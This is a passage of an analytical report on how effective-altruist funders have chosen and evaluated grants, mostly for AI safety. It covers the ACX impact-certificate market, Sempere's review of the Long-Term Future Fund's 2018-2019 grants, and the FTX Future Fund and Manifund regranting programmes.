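Much of the judging was simpler than he had expected, because he mainly had to check whether people had delivered what they promised. Afterwards, he thought that an organisation that selects early projects very carefully might do better than a competitive market. But he also suspected that limiting the market to rich people had excluded good investors, and the next round removed that limit.

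### The 2024 market for rejected applications

In 2024 investors could find good projects that Alexander had missed, but the obviously good ones already had funding, as Manifund noted in a review that spring.

Five funders agreed to consider buying certificates:

- the next round of ACX Grants
- the LTFF
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn
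- the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, for projects that help that movement grow
- the Animal Welfare Fund

Together they gave away between $5 million and $33 million a year, according to Manifund. None of them promised to buy anything, but they agreed to treat a finished project like a new application that was certain to succeed. Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten that if the LTFF would pay $20,000 for an AI safety conference with a 50% chance of going well, it should pay $40,000 for one that had gone well.

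In the first market, investors mostly had to guess the tastes of Alexander and his friends. The later market addressed this by having several buyers. A reader had suggested that the judges publish their first impressions of each proposal, which would have warned investors about the Polymarket project. Alexander replied that commenting on hundreds of applications would take longer than judging them. He hoped that investors would instead look at each fund's past grants to learn what it wanted. In practice, most projects suited only one or two of the five funds.

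Anyone could now invest, but investors could only donate any proceeds to other charities, not keep them. Alexander also said he wouldn't buy a certificate he valued at less than half its starting price, to avoid handling many tiny payments.

About 140 eligible applicants had expressed interest, but only 44 had completed the paperwork when the market opened in March 2024. The number of proposals later passed 50. Twelve raised the minimum they needed, for a total of about $50,000, compared with more than $1.3 million in direct grants. Investors bought at prices that valued the twelve projects at about $200,000 in total, so they would break even only if the funders paid at that rate.

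Not all of the $50,000 came from people risking their own money. When interest was weak, Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest. The donor Anton Makiievskyi funded this and added $5,000 for one volunteer whose comments had impressed him. These budgets came to about $17,000, a third of the total. The volunteers wrote thoughtful comments and mostly enjoyed the work, but some found the auctions and valuations extremely confusing, and others disliked being asked to seek a profit.

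Manifund ran a separate market that winter for projects to help the Manifold website, and paid $16,000 to 12 of them. The best had received no money from investors beforehand, which suggested to the organisers that a simple prize would have worked just as well. After these trials, Manifund wrote that it still hadn't found a case where certificates "led to better funding decisions".

### AI safety projects on the market

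In the 2024 call for applications on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander warned that AI safety proposals were more likely than others to end up on the impact market, because he found them hard to judge and worried about conflicts of interest. Investors in such a market may favour dangerous gambles, since they profit if a project succeeds but lose only their stake if it does great harm. Manifund was to screen out proposals with that risk, and Alexander encouraged the final buyers to refuse any project that could have done harm, even if it had turned out well.

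At least two projects connected with AI safety raised their minimum funding, according to Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*. One was the first year of AI Safety Tokyo, a local group, and the other distributed copies of the fan-fiction novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in Bangalore. The novel has drawn many readers into the rationality community, and Saul Munn of Manifund often heard alignment researchers say it started their interest. Alexander hadn't wanted to fund the Bangalore project himself, because people had been angry the last time someone spent charity money on printing the book, but he thought he might buy the certificates later if someone showed that the project had worked.

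A third funded project planned three videos, one about the risks of AI. A proposal to research how advanced AI might disrupt the economy didn't reach its minimum funding. Other proposals included a public Turing test, in which people try to tell a chatbot from a human, and a search for tasks at which language models don't improve with more training on text.

None of the funded projects offered the kind of technical alignment research that an LTFF specialist might judge better than a layman, so even a full set of results would show little about whether investors can choose alignment research well.

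### The missing valuations

The organisers originally planned to value the projects at the end of 2024, according to Manifold Markets' *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders*. In his 2025 call for applications on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander joked that he had forgotten the market's participants until Chen reminded him, and asked them to claim their money through a form. When he announced the new grants there in October 2025, he wrote that he hadn't "gotten to the impact certificates yet" and would announce the results later.

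He doesn't appear to have published any valuations or payments since then. Manifold users could bet on which certificates would sell for more than their original price in *Which of the following ACX Grants Impact Certificates will be bought back*, but this isn't a useful substitute because 19 of the 20 projects listed there were still at 50% in September 2025.

When Alexander opened the market, he warned investors that the buyers might lose interest, run out of money or prefer new applications. He didn't mention a long delay, which also makes certificates less attractive because investors can't put their money into another project until someone buys their certificates.

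## The Long-Term Future Fund's 2018 and 2019 grants, judged by an outsider

The results of the 2024 impact market are still missing, but an outsider has judged two early grant rounds run by the LTFF, one of the market's possible buyers. Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) covers the 28 grants that the fund's managers recommended in November 2018 and April 2019. Most went to people working on AI safety, forecasting or ways to improve reasoning. The managers knew these fields far better than Alexander knew biology, so the two rounds are an example of grants chosen by experts.

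### How the managers chose

Under Nick Beckstead, who ran its first two rounds, the fund mostly supported established organisations and explained little. Five managers, Alex Zhu, Helen Toner, Matt Fallshaw, Matt Wage and Oliver Habryka, announced the next grants in *Long Term Future Fund November Grant Decisions* (2018). They hurried to finish before the year-end donation season. More than 50 small projects applied. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018), the managers left about $25,000 of their $120,000 unspent because they had no time to check many promising applicants. Their five grants totalled $95,500. The largest, $40,000, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of AI alignment.

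The April 2019 round was almost ten times as large, thanks to an unexpected donation of about $715,000. Habryka described the selection in the comments on his *Long-Term Future Fund: April 2019 grant recommendations* (2019), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Each manager scored almost 100 applications from −5 to +5, mostly without consulting the others. The managers then discussed every proposal that at least one of them liked.

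Some managers thought this favoured projects that everyone found vaguely good over projects that excited anyone. Halfway through, they tried another method. Each manager could allocate 15% of the budget at their own discretion, unless a colleague objected, and could suggest uses for 45%. They added up these suggestions until the money ran out. The new method gave more weight to individual enthusiasm but added only one grant and dropped another, perhaps because the managers had already talked through every serious candidate.

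Connections mattered more. Habryka wrote that he had passed over some applicants with good plans because he couldn't assess them in the time he had. He estimated that an unfamiliar applicant needed at least five extra hours of interviews and reference checks, and often ten. Doing this for the whole round would have taken unpaid volunteers 250 to 500 hours. He had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 grantees he wrote about, but someone on the team usually knew someone who could vouch for an applicant.

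Habryka's 14 explanations were unusually long and included his doubts. He recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student trying to define mathematically how much an AI changes its surroundings. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), he wrote that the research was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of alignment, but he admired how Turner had taught himself the subject and relied on other researchers who thought better of the ideas. One reader found the explanations more informative than a typical GiveWell report. When rejected applicants asked for feedback, as the food supply researchers at ALLFED did, Habryka also posted detailed criticism of their proposals.

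By the end of the year, the managers no longer had time to give more than brief reasons for their grants, as Habryka wrote in *Long-Term Future Fund: November 2019 short grant writeups*.

### The grants that readers attacked

The April announcement drew more than 180 comments, some hostile. Several readers objected to a $28,000 grant for printing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the novel that Alexander later declined to pay for in Bangalore. Mikhail Yagudin wanted to give about 650 sets, at up to $43 each, to medallists at two international mathematics competitions. One reader argued that nobody had shown this to be among the best uses of the money, that introductions to effective altruism were cheaper and more relevant, and that these medallists had little need for lessons in reasoning. Others feared that a 2,000-page book would put off people who might have read a booklet.

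Habryka replied that he wanted to help exceptionally able people think clearly about the long-term future, not to recruit teenagers into a movement. The competitions' organisers had read this book and liked it, and he doubted that they would have handed out the alternatives.

Critics thought Lauren Lee's $20,000 grant looked like a favour to an insider. She had burnt out as an instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, and planned to work on preventing burnout in others. One reader thought someone with two years in the field should have more results to show.

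CFAR received $150,000, the largest grant of the two rounds, although Habryka had several concerns about it. Readers asked why he hadn't recommended a smaller sum or attached conditions. He answered that conditions encourage an organisation to do the minimum needed to satisfy the funder and to be less open about its problems.

Some readers thought the fund should have bought shares in the forecasting company Metaculus instead of giving it $70,000. Another reader asked why Ought, a non-profit working on AI alignment, needed $50,000 when the fund's managers had said it was shorter on staff than on money.

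An anonymous critic's list of bad grants included "$39,000 to make unsuccessful youtube videos", meaning the grant to Robert Miles, who explains AI alignment to a general audience. Several readers defended it as one of the most obvious choices on the list, because Miles already had the technical knowledge, video skills and an audience. One reader who read the whole discussion found repeated, unresolved objections to four grants, which made up 15% of the money.

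The criticism seems to have changed little. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the recommendations, paid 21 of the 23 grants. It turned down Lee's grant on legal grounds, and a private donor funded Lee instead. A different private donor paid for the novels before the Centre had decided on them. Some readers worried that such harsh comments would discourage grantmakers from explaining themselves, but Habryka said he was quite happy with how the discussion had gone.

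### Sempere's count

Sempere briefly searched for each grantee on Google, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers. He consulted few people and aimed for "80% of value in 20% of the time". Every grantee had had at least two years to produce something.

Sempere was an outsider to the fund, but he was working with one of its grantees, Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the evaluation and had received $90,000 in the two rounds for forecasting projects. Sempere left out five grants worth $195,000, which he didn't name, because of possible conflicts of interest. His total of 28 grants matches the number of recommendations, so he apparently included the two that private donors paid for.

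| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did better than expected | 6 | 26% | $178,500 | 22% |
| Did about as well as expected | 5 | 22% | $147,250 | 18% |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 | 13% | $80,000 | 10% |
| Failed | 3 | 13% | $110,000 | 13% |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | 26% | $287,900 | 36% |
| **Total** | **23** | | **$803,650** | |

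Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. Without the six that Sempere couldn't judge, the share is 65% (11 of 17). If all six did at least that well, it would be 74% (17 of 23).

By money, the successful share is only 41%, and the $150,000 grant to CFAR probably accounts for the difference. That grant is too large for any row except the last, and it can't be one of the five excluded grants, because no four others would bring their total to exactly $195,000. Without CFAR, the successful share of the money rises to 50%. Placing CFAR in the last row assumes that Sempere used the fund's published amounts, but his overall total is $20,000 lower than the fund's.

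Sempere called the outcome "a 30 to 40% success rate", which is lower than any of these figures, and didn't explain how he reached it. He may have counted money instead of grants, which gives 41%. He may have counted only the grants that beat expectations, which make up 35% of the 17 he could judge. Or he may have divided by all 28 recommendations, which makes the 11 successes 39% of the grants and 33% of the money. That last reading fits his range best, but it treats five grants he never evaluated as failures. The range from 48% to 74% is a fairer summary of his table, though it doesn't allow for chance in so small a sample.

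The first ACX cohort also had a delivered share of 48%, but the match is a coincidence because the two figures use different criteria. Sempere told a reader that he had asked whether each grant achieved its stated purpose or, if the plan had changed, something similarly valuable. If the four ACX projects that changed course also counted as successes, that cohort's share would be 58%.

Another reader asked Sempere whose expectations he meant. He admitted that this was tricky, because the grants differed in field and size, and said he had judged each one on its own terms. The ambiguity matters most for long shots, because a project that a manager gave a 10% chance of success can fail and still meet the manager's expectations.

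Sempere was disappointed by the result at first, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One commenter's immediate reaction was that results this good showed the fund was taking too little risk. Another reader saw evidence of good forecasting, since six of the 17 grants did better than expected, five did as expected and six did worse.

None of these readers could tell from the table whether the rounds had produced a great success. One pointed out that a single grant, even one that had fallen short of the managers' hopes, might be responsible for 99% of the good done. Sempere agreed that leaving out the total value was one of the weaker parts of his evaluation.

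### The videos and the Moscow hub

Sempere published two of his individual evaluations. One was of Miles, whose videos averaged about 20,000 views when he received his $39,000 grant. The nine videos he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. If the fund had paid that amount in each of the two years, each view would have cost about 8 cents (Sempere wrote 7). Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so the fund deserved only part of the credit, but Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap.

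Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. The critic who had called the videos unsuccessful was wrong at least about their reach. The effect of the views is less clear, because the videos were meant to produce researchers, donors or some broader change in society, and Sempere had no measure of those.

The fund has continued to support Miles. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues' report on the eleven months to March 2024 describes a new grant of $121,575, with $71,000 for Miles himself and the rest for contractors and other expenses. His videos now typically got between 100,000 and 200,000 views, more than almost any other technical material on AI safety. But he had released nothing for about a year until a long video came out shortly before the report. If the new grant produced only one video with 200,000 views, each view would cost about 60 cents. The grant also paid for other work,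 such as a large online FAQ, which Zhang considered less valuable than the videos.

The other published evaluation covered Kocherga, a meeting place in Moscow for effective altruists and members of the rationality community. Its organiser, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, received $50,000. Sempere found the project hard to judge because he is not Russian, and he relied on Matyuhin's account. According to Matyuhin, the grant kept Kocherga running until 2020, when it became financially independent. It moved its activities to Zoom, where it had 8 to 12 events and 100 to 120 registrations a week.

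Sempere judged that this grant had been as successful as expected, and noted that the case for Kocherga's impact was much the same as it had been three years earlier. The rating is fair, since the application had asked for help with running costs until the hub could support itself. But after three years, a donor might also have hoped for evidence of what its members had gone on to do. The account dates from June 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it doesn't show whether Kocherga still exists.

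### Experience of the same work

Sempere observed that grantees did significantly better when they had already done the kind of work they were applying to do. Miles is an obvious example. One of Sempere's collaborators, who had read all the evaluations, agreed and said that such a record is different from prestige. This lesson is more practical than Alexander's about credentials, because a funder can ask to see earlier work.

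Sempere gave no figures for the pattern, though, and his method probably exaggerated it. An experienced person usually has a website, publications or an audience that a quick search will find. A beginner who made equal progress but published nothing would be more likely to end up in the last row of the table. Sempere also acknowledged that funding people only after they have proved themselves has drawbacks, such as favouring applicants who can afford to work unpaid at first.

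His other observations were more tentative. Conferences and workshops generally took place as planned. Individuals did better than organisations, but there were few organisations to compare them with. Most individual researchers did well, and those who didn't seemed to have had vaguer plans. But Sempere suspected that he was calling some plans vague because they had failed. He had seen only the managers' published reasons for the grants, not the applications.

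### Whether to publish the failures

Sempere showed the full set of evaluations to some of the fund's managers but decided not to publish it. He thought most of the unsuccessful grantees had taken reasonable risks, and publication might distress them or lead others to treat them badly. His judgements were also speculative, and a mistake could harm someone disproportionately. He asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether he should have published everything, everything but the most embarrassing cases, or only the favourable evaluations.

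Several readers thought that organisations asking the public for money should expect public criticism, but they were less sure about individuals. One suggested letting grantees veto their own evaluations, and a 2019 grantee volunteered to have theirs published. Another reader feared that people would stop applying for speculative grants if strangers might later call their projects failures based on incomplete information.

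Aaron Gertler argued that an evaluator who finds nothing after a quick search should call the outcome unclear, even if the project ought to have left public results. For example, someone who never published a promised book may have been seriously ill. Sempere replied that finding nothing is still evidence of failure. He had also followed up on some of these grants and found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

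Both arguments can be right. Suppose half of all projects succeed, and a brief search finds enough information to judge 80% of the successes but only 40% of the failures. Out of 100 projects, the search would be unable to judge 10 successes and 30 failures. Each of those 40 projects would have a 25% chance of having succeeded, so an evaluator should lower the estimate for the round as a whole. But anyone who publicly called all 40 failures would be wrong about one in four of them. If the same figures applied to Sempere's six unknown grants, one or two of them probably succeeded, which would put the success rate for the round at about 54%.

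Because the evaluations are private, nobody else can check them, and a reader who disagreed with a few ratings might get a very different total. The table also doesn't fully protect the grantees' privacy, because a few grants had unusual amounts that fit into only one row. Alexander's follow-ups name the failures but rely mostly on the grantees' own accounts, which are easier on the grantees than a stranger's verdict but less independent.

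The executive director of EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organisation, welcomed Sempere's work and wanted to pay for more of it. One idea was to pay $2,000 for any evaluation that Forum readers rated highly enough, whatever its conclusions. The director worried that evaluators paid by the fund might slant their conclusions in its favour, or that others would suspect them of doing so.

### Follow-ups since 2021

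Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done such a review. Habryka had explained in 2019 that the managers didn't have time for proper follow-ups. He planned to examine past results when grantees applied again. That works for someone like Miles, who returns for more money, but a project may never be reviewed if its grantee doesn't reapply.

Sempere's evaluation still appears to be the only public count of outcomes for whole LTFF rounds. Later accounts cover individual grants, such as the 2021 retrospective by the organisers of Catalyst, a biosecurity meeting that received $26,250 in April 2019.

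In the 2024 report, Zhang and colleagues followed up a few grants they had picked out as interesting. Gabriel Mukobi, who received $40,680 for a master's degree at Stanford, produced several publications, was admitted to four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to, and finished early enough that he didn't need all the money. Joshua Clymer used $1,500 of computing time to test whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also do so on hard ones. He and his co-authors found that the models often don't, and published the test for others to use.

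The third case, Logan Smith's $40,000 grant, was harder to judge. It led to work on interpretability similar to research that Anthropic later published. Zhang thought this kind of research, by Anthropic and independent researchers, included some of the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who read a draft strongly disagreed, arguing that Anthropic's work was much more valuable because only it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. Zhang found the objection plausible but admitted to lacking the technical expertise to settle it.

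## Regranting and volunteer rounds for AI safety since 2022

The LTFF's managers tended to favour applicants whom someone on the team could vouch for, because they lacked the time to check strangers. Regranting relies on this kind of personal knowledge by design. It gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who can offer money to people they already know or have sought out. A project needs to convince only one regrantor rather than a committee. The organisation behind the programme usually checks only that a grant is legal, fits its charitable purpose and is unlikely to do harm.

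### The Future Fund's three ways of choosing

The FTX Future Fund pioneered regranting among effective altruist funders. In February 2022 it announced that it had invited 21 regrantors, with budgets that would mostly range from $250,000 to a few million dollars and expire after six months. It promised to pay them based on the amount and quality of their grantmaking, and it kept their names private. By April it had more than 100 regrantors. The fund also held a three-week open call for applications, and its staff made grants directly.

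Four months after the launch, *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) compared the three methods, which together had produced 262 grants and investments worth roughly $130 million.

| Method | Grants | Money | Of which for AI | The staff's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $11 million | The most exciting of the three |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $5 million | Fine, but too much work |
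| Staff's own choices | 25 | $73 million | $5 million | Good, but hard to expand |

More than 1,700 people answered the open call, and 4% of them received funding. The staff had hoped to attract technology founders from outside their circle, but most of the good applications came from effective altruists or people already working in the fund's areas of interest. One reader replied that three weeks is very little time for an outsider with a full-time job to develop a proposal. Another, who followed FTX's founder on Twitter, didn't hear about the call until mid-April, after it had closed.

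The staff thought their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour as the open call. A reader asked whether that estimate counted the regrantors' hours. If it didn't, some of the staff time saved was work that the regrantors now did.

The staff said that most of the regrants went to projects they wouldn't otherwise have known about, and that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, measured by money, without deferring to the regrantor. By that account, regrantors helped more by finding projects than by judging them differently. But 11 large grants made up $23 million of the $31 million, and the 110 smallest came to only $2 million, so the staff could have disagreed with all 110 and still reported 80%.

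One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund Leach to work full-time on biosecurity. According to the fund, it approved the grant within 24 hours, just in time for Leach to turn down a law firm. This is unusually direct evidence that a grant changed someone's career, though it came too early to show what the work achieved. More than half of the regrantors, however, had made no grants.

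Readers also argued about keeping the regrantors' names secret. Publishing the names would help applicants find the right person, but several readers feared that regrantors would be flooded with requests, or that someone might study a regrantor's whole blog to design a proposal the regrantor couldn't resist. One of these readers conceded that secrecy had risks too, such as nepotism.

The fund judged its grants by how promising they looked, since none had had time to produce much. It planned to review them more systematically when the trial ended in the autumn. It had also chosen some of its regrantors partly at random, and a reader pointed out that this could help show which kinds of grantmaker do better. FTX collapsed in November and the fund shut down with it, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund* page. The fund doesn't appear to have published the review, so there seems to be no count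 of outcomes for the largest trial of regranting.

### A round of $6,000

That same month, three volunteers invited applications for grants of up to $2,000 from $6,000 of their own money (Leong, Morenikeji and Kristoffersson, *AI Safety Microgrant Round*, 2022). They thought individual donors mattered more now that funding was scarcer, and they wanted to test whether a round this small could work.

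The organisers avoided technical research because it would be hard to evaluate, and looked for projects that bring people into AI safety. For instance, $2,000 could pay two facilitators for a local course. One organiser had earlier paid $200 towards ten maths lessons, and the student used the results to win a further grant. The organisers didn't want to give $2,000 to a project that would still need another $6,000, or to add an eleventh fellow to a programme of ten. Their money had to cover at least a quarter of the cost or make some qualitative difference.

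These are sensible rules for a small donor, because they exclude most projects that would have gone ahead anyway. But the organisers don't appear to have published the winners or any results, so the outcomes are unknown. The application form took under 15 minutes, and shortlisted applicants also had a call. Even so, if the three organisers had spent a total of 40 hours on the round and valued their time at $50 an hour, their work would have cost $2,000, a third as much as the grants.

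When someone asked in June 2023 whether the round was still open, Leong replied that it had been a one-time thing. Two larger organisations, Nonlinear and Lightcone, had since run grant rounds, and he saw no need for another of his own.

### From a budget to a payment on Manifund

Manifund revived regranting in 2023 with $1.5 million from an anonymous donor and smaller sums from others. At launch, it gave 14 regrantors $50,000 to $400,000 each and expected the program to suit people who needed $1,000 to $200,000.

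A donor pays the money to Manifund's charity and can decide how to divide it among regrantors. Each regrantor picks a project, often after talking with the person running it, and explains the choice in writing. Manifund checks that the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with its mission, then credits the money to the grantee's account on the site for the grantee to withdraw. The process was meant to take less than two weeks. People who don't know a regrantor can post a proposal on the site and wait for a regrantor or other donor to take an interest.

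Unlike the Future Fund, Manifund publishes almost everything, including the regrantor's name, the recipient, the amount and the reasons. It advises people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere. Manifund did not pay its regrantors at first, because Austin Chen suspected that the Future Fund's payments had created bad incentives.

This openness drew criticism almost at once. A reader noticed that Rachel Weinberg, a regrantor with a $50,000 budget, was Chen's partner and had little experience, and asked whether Manifund was giving privileges to friends. Chen replied that they were by then married, that she was the site's programmer, and that both of them needed to make grants to build a good tool for others. That is a reasonable explanation for having them test the software, but not evidence that they would choose the best projects. The reader couldn't have raised the same question about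 the Future Fund's regrantors, because that list was private.

Regrantors were slow to spend at first. A week after the launch, Manifund's *What we're funding (week 1)* said the number and size of the grants were disappointing. The public launch seems to have helped, since within a month Manifund had received 60 requests and committed $670,000. By the end of the year it had made 54 grants, according to its annual review.

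Manifund's *Where regrantors give* is a full public list of the regrants. As of July 2026, it showed 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million. It includes the amounts and the regrantors' reasons, but to find out what came of a grant, readers have to look for updates on each project.

### What became of six regrants

Manifund has published two reviews of its AI safety regrants, and between them they describe 11 of the 201 projects. This table covers six.

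| Project | Regrants | Purpose | Reported result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,200 | Test a new approach to interpretability | Several papers and a lasting research group | Delivered |
| Rob Long | $7,200 | Five weeks of research on AI consciousness | He later founded Eleos AI | Delivered |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 | A game about interpretability | Widely used research tools | Changed course |
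| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 | Questions that test for dangerous knowledge | A standard test in its subfield | Delivered |
| Shallow review of AI safety | $9,000 | A guide to current research | Published, with fewer readers' votes than the last one | Delivered |
| Epoch AI | $200,000 | Pilot of a confidential benchmark | None reported | Unknown |

These six can't yield a success rate, because Manifund chose most of them for their success. For its more recent review, *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund's staff asked an AI model to rank all the regrants in retrospect and used six of the model's top eight. They argue that a few large successes can prove a programme's worth, which is true only if those successes are as valuable as they look and depended on the grants.

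#### Timaeus

Timaeus is Manifund's main example of a successful grant. In 2023 Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues sought funding to spend six months exploring developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. Evan Hubinger, who now leads a team at Anthropic, gave most of the money. He had mentored Hoogland in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, so he knew things about Hoogland that an application couldn't show.

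The group published papers and held a conference within months. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, the earlier of the two reviews, Richardson concluded that the grant had answered its question and that the approach was worth pursuing, but he admitted that he wasn't well placed to judge the research itself.

Timaeus then received money from larger funders, including $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund later in 2023 and $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution, which has $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation's largest AI safety grant so far.

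Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the first regrants like shares in a startup. Timaeus raised about $600,000 in 2023. If Timaeus deserves credit for a fifth of Resolution's grant, its share is $32 million, or 53 times what it raised that year. By this calculation, the original $143,200 in regrants would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for all its regranting.

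The calculation assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of itself every year. Like Alexander's figure of a 5% stake in his startups, it ignores how later sales would shrink the first investors' share. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the regrants would be worth $3.9 million, less than the whole budget. The one-fifth credit is also a guess, though Manifund considers it conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus.

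A more basic problem is that the 53-fold return measures fundraising. A company's share price ultimately depends on what customers will pay for its products, whereas a charity's next grant shows that another funder approved of it, and that funder may be wrong or may have been influenced by the first. The return is good evidence that Hubinger anticipated what Coefficient Giving would like, but little evidence of how much safer the research has made AI.

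Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway. Hoogland says that the regrants let the group start months earlier and that the public endorsements helped persuade other funders. The earlier start is the best-supported benefit, and it may have been worth the $143,200.

#### Smaller sums, and larger ones

Rob Long's grant was much smaller, at $7,200. He was an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, but was spending his time on job applications. Joel Becker, a regrantor, found this absurd and paid for five weeks of research. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". Someone of his standing might well have founded Eleos anyway, but such a small grant would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance only slightly.

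Neuronpedia was a game when it received its first funding, $2,500. Its developer turned it into open-source tools that researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to study the inner workings of models. Joseph Bloom, who had a separate $25,000 regrant, worked with Neuronpedia on some of these tools and now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. Regrantors could hardly have predicted this from the game, so it supports making small, speculative grants more than it shows that regrantors can pick winners.

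The $190,000 for the WMDP benchmark paid consultants to help write about 3,600 questions on hazardous knowledge, including biological weapons and hacking. Researchers use the questions to check whether they have made a model forget such knowledge. Of the six grants, this one's result is the easiest for an outsider to confirm.

Gavin Leech's review of AI safety research is the weakest of the documented results. He asked for $8,000 to $17,000 and received about $26,000 from regrantors, Open Philanthropy and other donors. The review came out in December 2024 and was about as thorough as the previous year's, but it got roughly half as many votes on LessWrong. The more expensive version was supposed to include a polished report for policymakers, but the report never appeared. The surplus went towards the next edition. Richardson would still have made the grant, but Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors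 who funded the review, was less enthusiastic.

Neither review describes a regrant that failed outright, though with 201 projects, many of them tiny or speculative, there must be some. The least is known about the $200,000 grant for the Epoch AI benchmark, whose proposal was so confidential that Richardson couldn't tell what it would test or who would own it. That secrecy undoes the main advantage of a public platform, which is that the public can assess its grants. Richardson also worried that a new benchmark might help companies make their models more capable.

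### What Manifund's staff think makes a good regrantor

Richardson thought three regrants were poor fits for the programme, though he didn't call them bad. Two of these were Epoch's and a $100,000 regrant to SaferAI, a French group working on AI risk management. He thought SaferAI's leaders might lack the experience to manage its rapid growth. Adam Gleave, who made the SaferAI grant, still supports it. He replied that SaferAI is one of very few groups of its kind to gain influence in Europe and can't take Open Philanthropy's money.

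The third was $250,000 from Dan Hendrycks to AI Frontiers, an online magazine published by the centre he directs. Richardson liked the magazine, but donors can give to the centre directly, and they don't learn what Hendrycks thinks of other people's work when he funds his own. Hendrycks objected that the magazine was only weeks old and that WMDP, a similar case, would have been a fairer example.

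Chen saw a pattern in the three, in which a single, extremely busy regrantor had given $100,000 or more to an organisation that already had plenty of money. He qualified each part of this, noting that busy people are often busy because they are good and that one large bet is sometimes right.

Richardson would have had more confidence in the Epoch grant if several regrantors had backed it, as they had Timaeus. But the Timaeus example is weaker than it looks, because Weinberg and Ryan Kidd were at least partly following Hubinger. According to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, they added their money because he had already given his and endorsed the project.

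Public budgets can also have the opposite effect, with each regrantor waiting for someone else to pay. Chen remembers a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), though everyone thought both were obviously good. One commenter proposed that a large funder who later supports a project should repay the small one who came first. Regrantors would then gain by funding the projects they expect others to want.

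In 2026 Chen wrote that any grant programme needs five things: money, taste, deal flow, hustle and trust. Taste is the ability to tell good projects from bad, and he warned that everyone believes they have it. Deal flow, a term from investing, is the supply of opportunities that reach a funder. Hustle means chasing people, arranging introductions and getting payments out. The other four depend on trust, since a donor who doubts the grantmaker's taste won't give money. Chen thinks funders overrate intelligence and underrate deal flow and hustle.

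Hubinger had unusual access to funding opportunities because he mentored young researchers, while Becker seems to have succeeded largely through hustle. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker reports being the first donor to nearly all his grantees, most of whom later raised significant sums elsewhere. The main exception at the time was ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology that received more of his budget than any other project. It has since found other funders and grown from a part-time operation to five full-time staff, so an earlier count would have classed the project he funded most as a disappointment.

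Manifund also argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. A newcomer starts with the best opportunity they know, while a professional with millions to spend has already funded the best ones and moved on to weaker ones. But the newcomer's best opportunity may still be worse than the professional's hundredth, and Manifund gives examples of successes without comparing the two groups.

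### The programme in 2026

The 2025 budgets lasted until June 2026. By then, regrantors had made 146 grants worth about $2 million, roughly three-quarters of them for $10,000 or less. But a quarter of the money went to two organizations. Forethought, which researches how society might handle superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors, and Lightcone, the well-established organization that runs LessWrong, received $135,000. Apart Research, the ACX grantee that had seemed to need money urgently, received $115,000.

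Many of these grants are too recent to judge. Becker's $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, dates from April 2026.

Manifund wants to raise at least $2 million for the next cycle, and would prefer $5 million. Its *Who we'd like as regrantors* lists 34 people the staff would like to give $50,000 each if Manifund raises $2 million. They include earlier regrantors, employees of AI companies, investors, and four people who received early Manifund money, including Hoogland and Long. The staff want to give larger budgets to people who have chosen grants well before. That is a good principle if grantees' later fundraising fairly measures how well a regrantor chose, but it could also reward regrantors for backing whatever large foundations already like.

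Manifund now also invites people with at least $50,000 of their own to become regrantors, and handles the contracts and payments for them. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, has tried something similar on a smaller scale. He asked for unusual ideas that more cautious funders might refuse, and had made ten grants of $10,000 by the time Manifund published *Find funding fast*. Donors who choose grants themselves don't have to rely on anyone else's judgment, but nobody reviews their choices.

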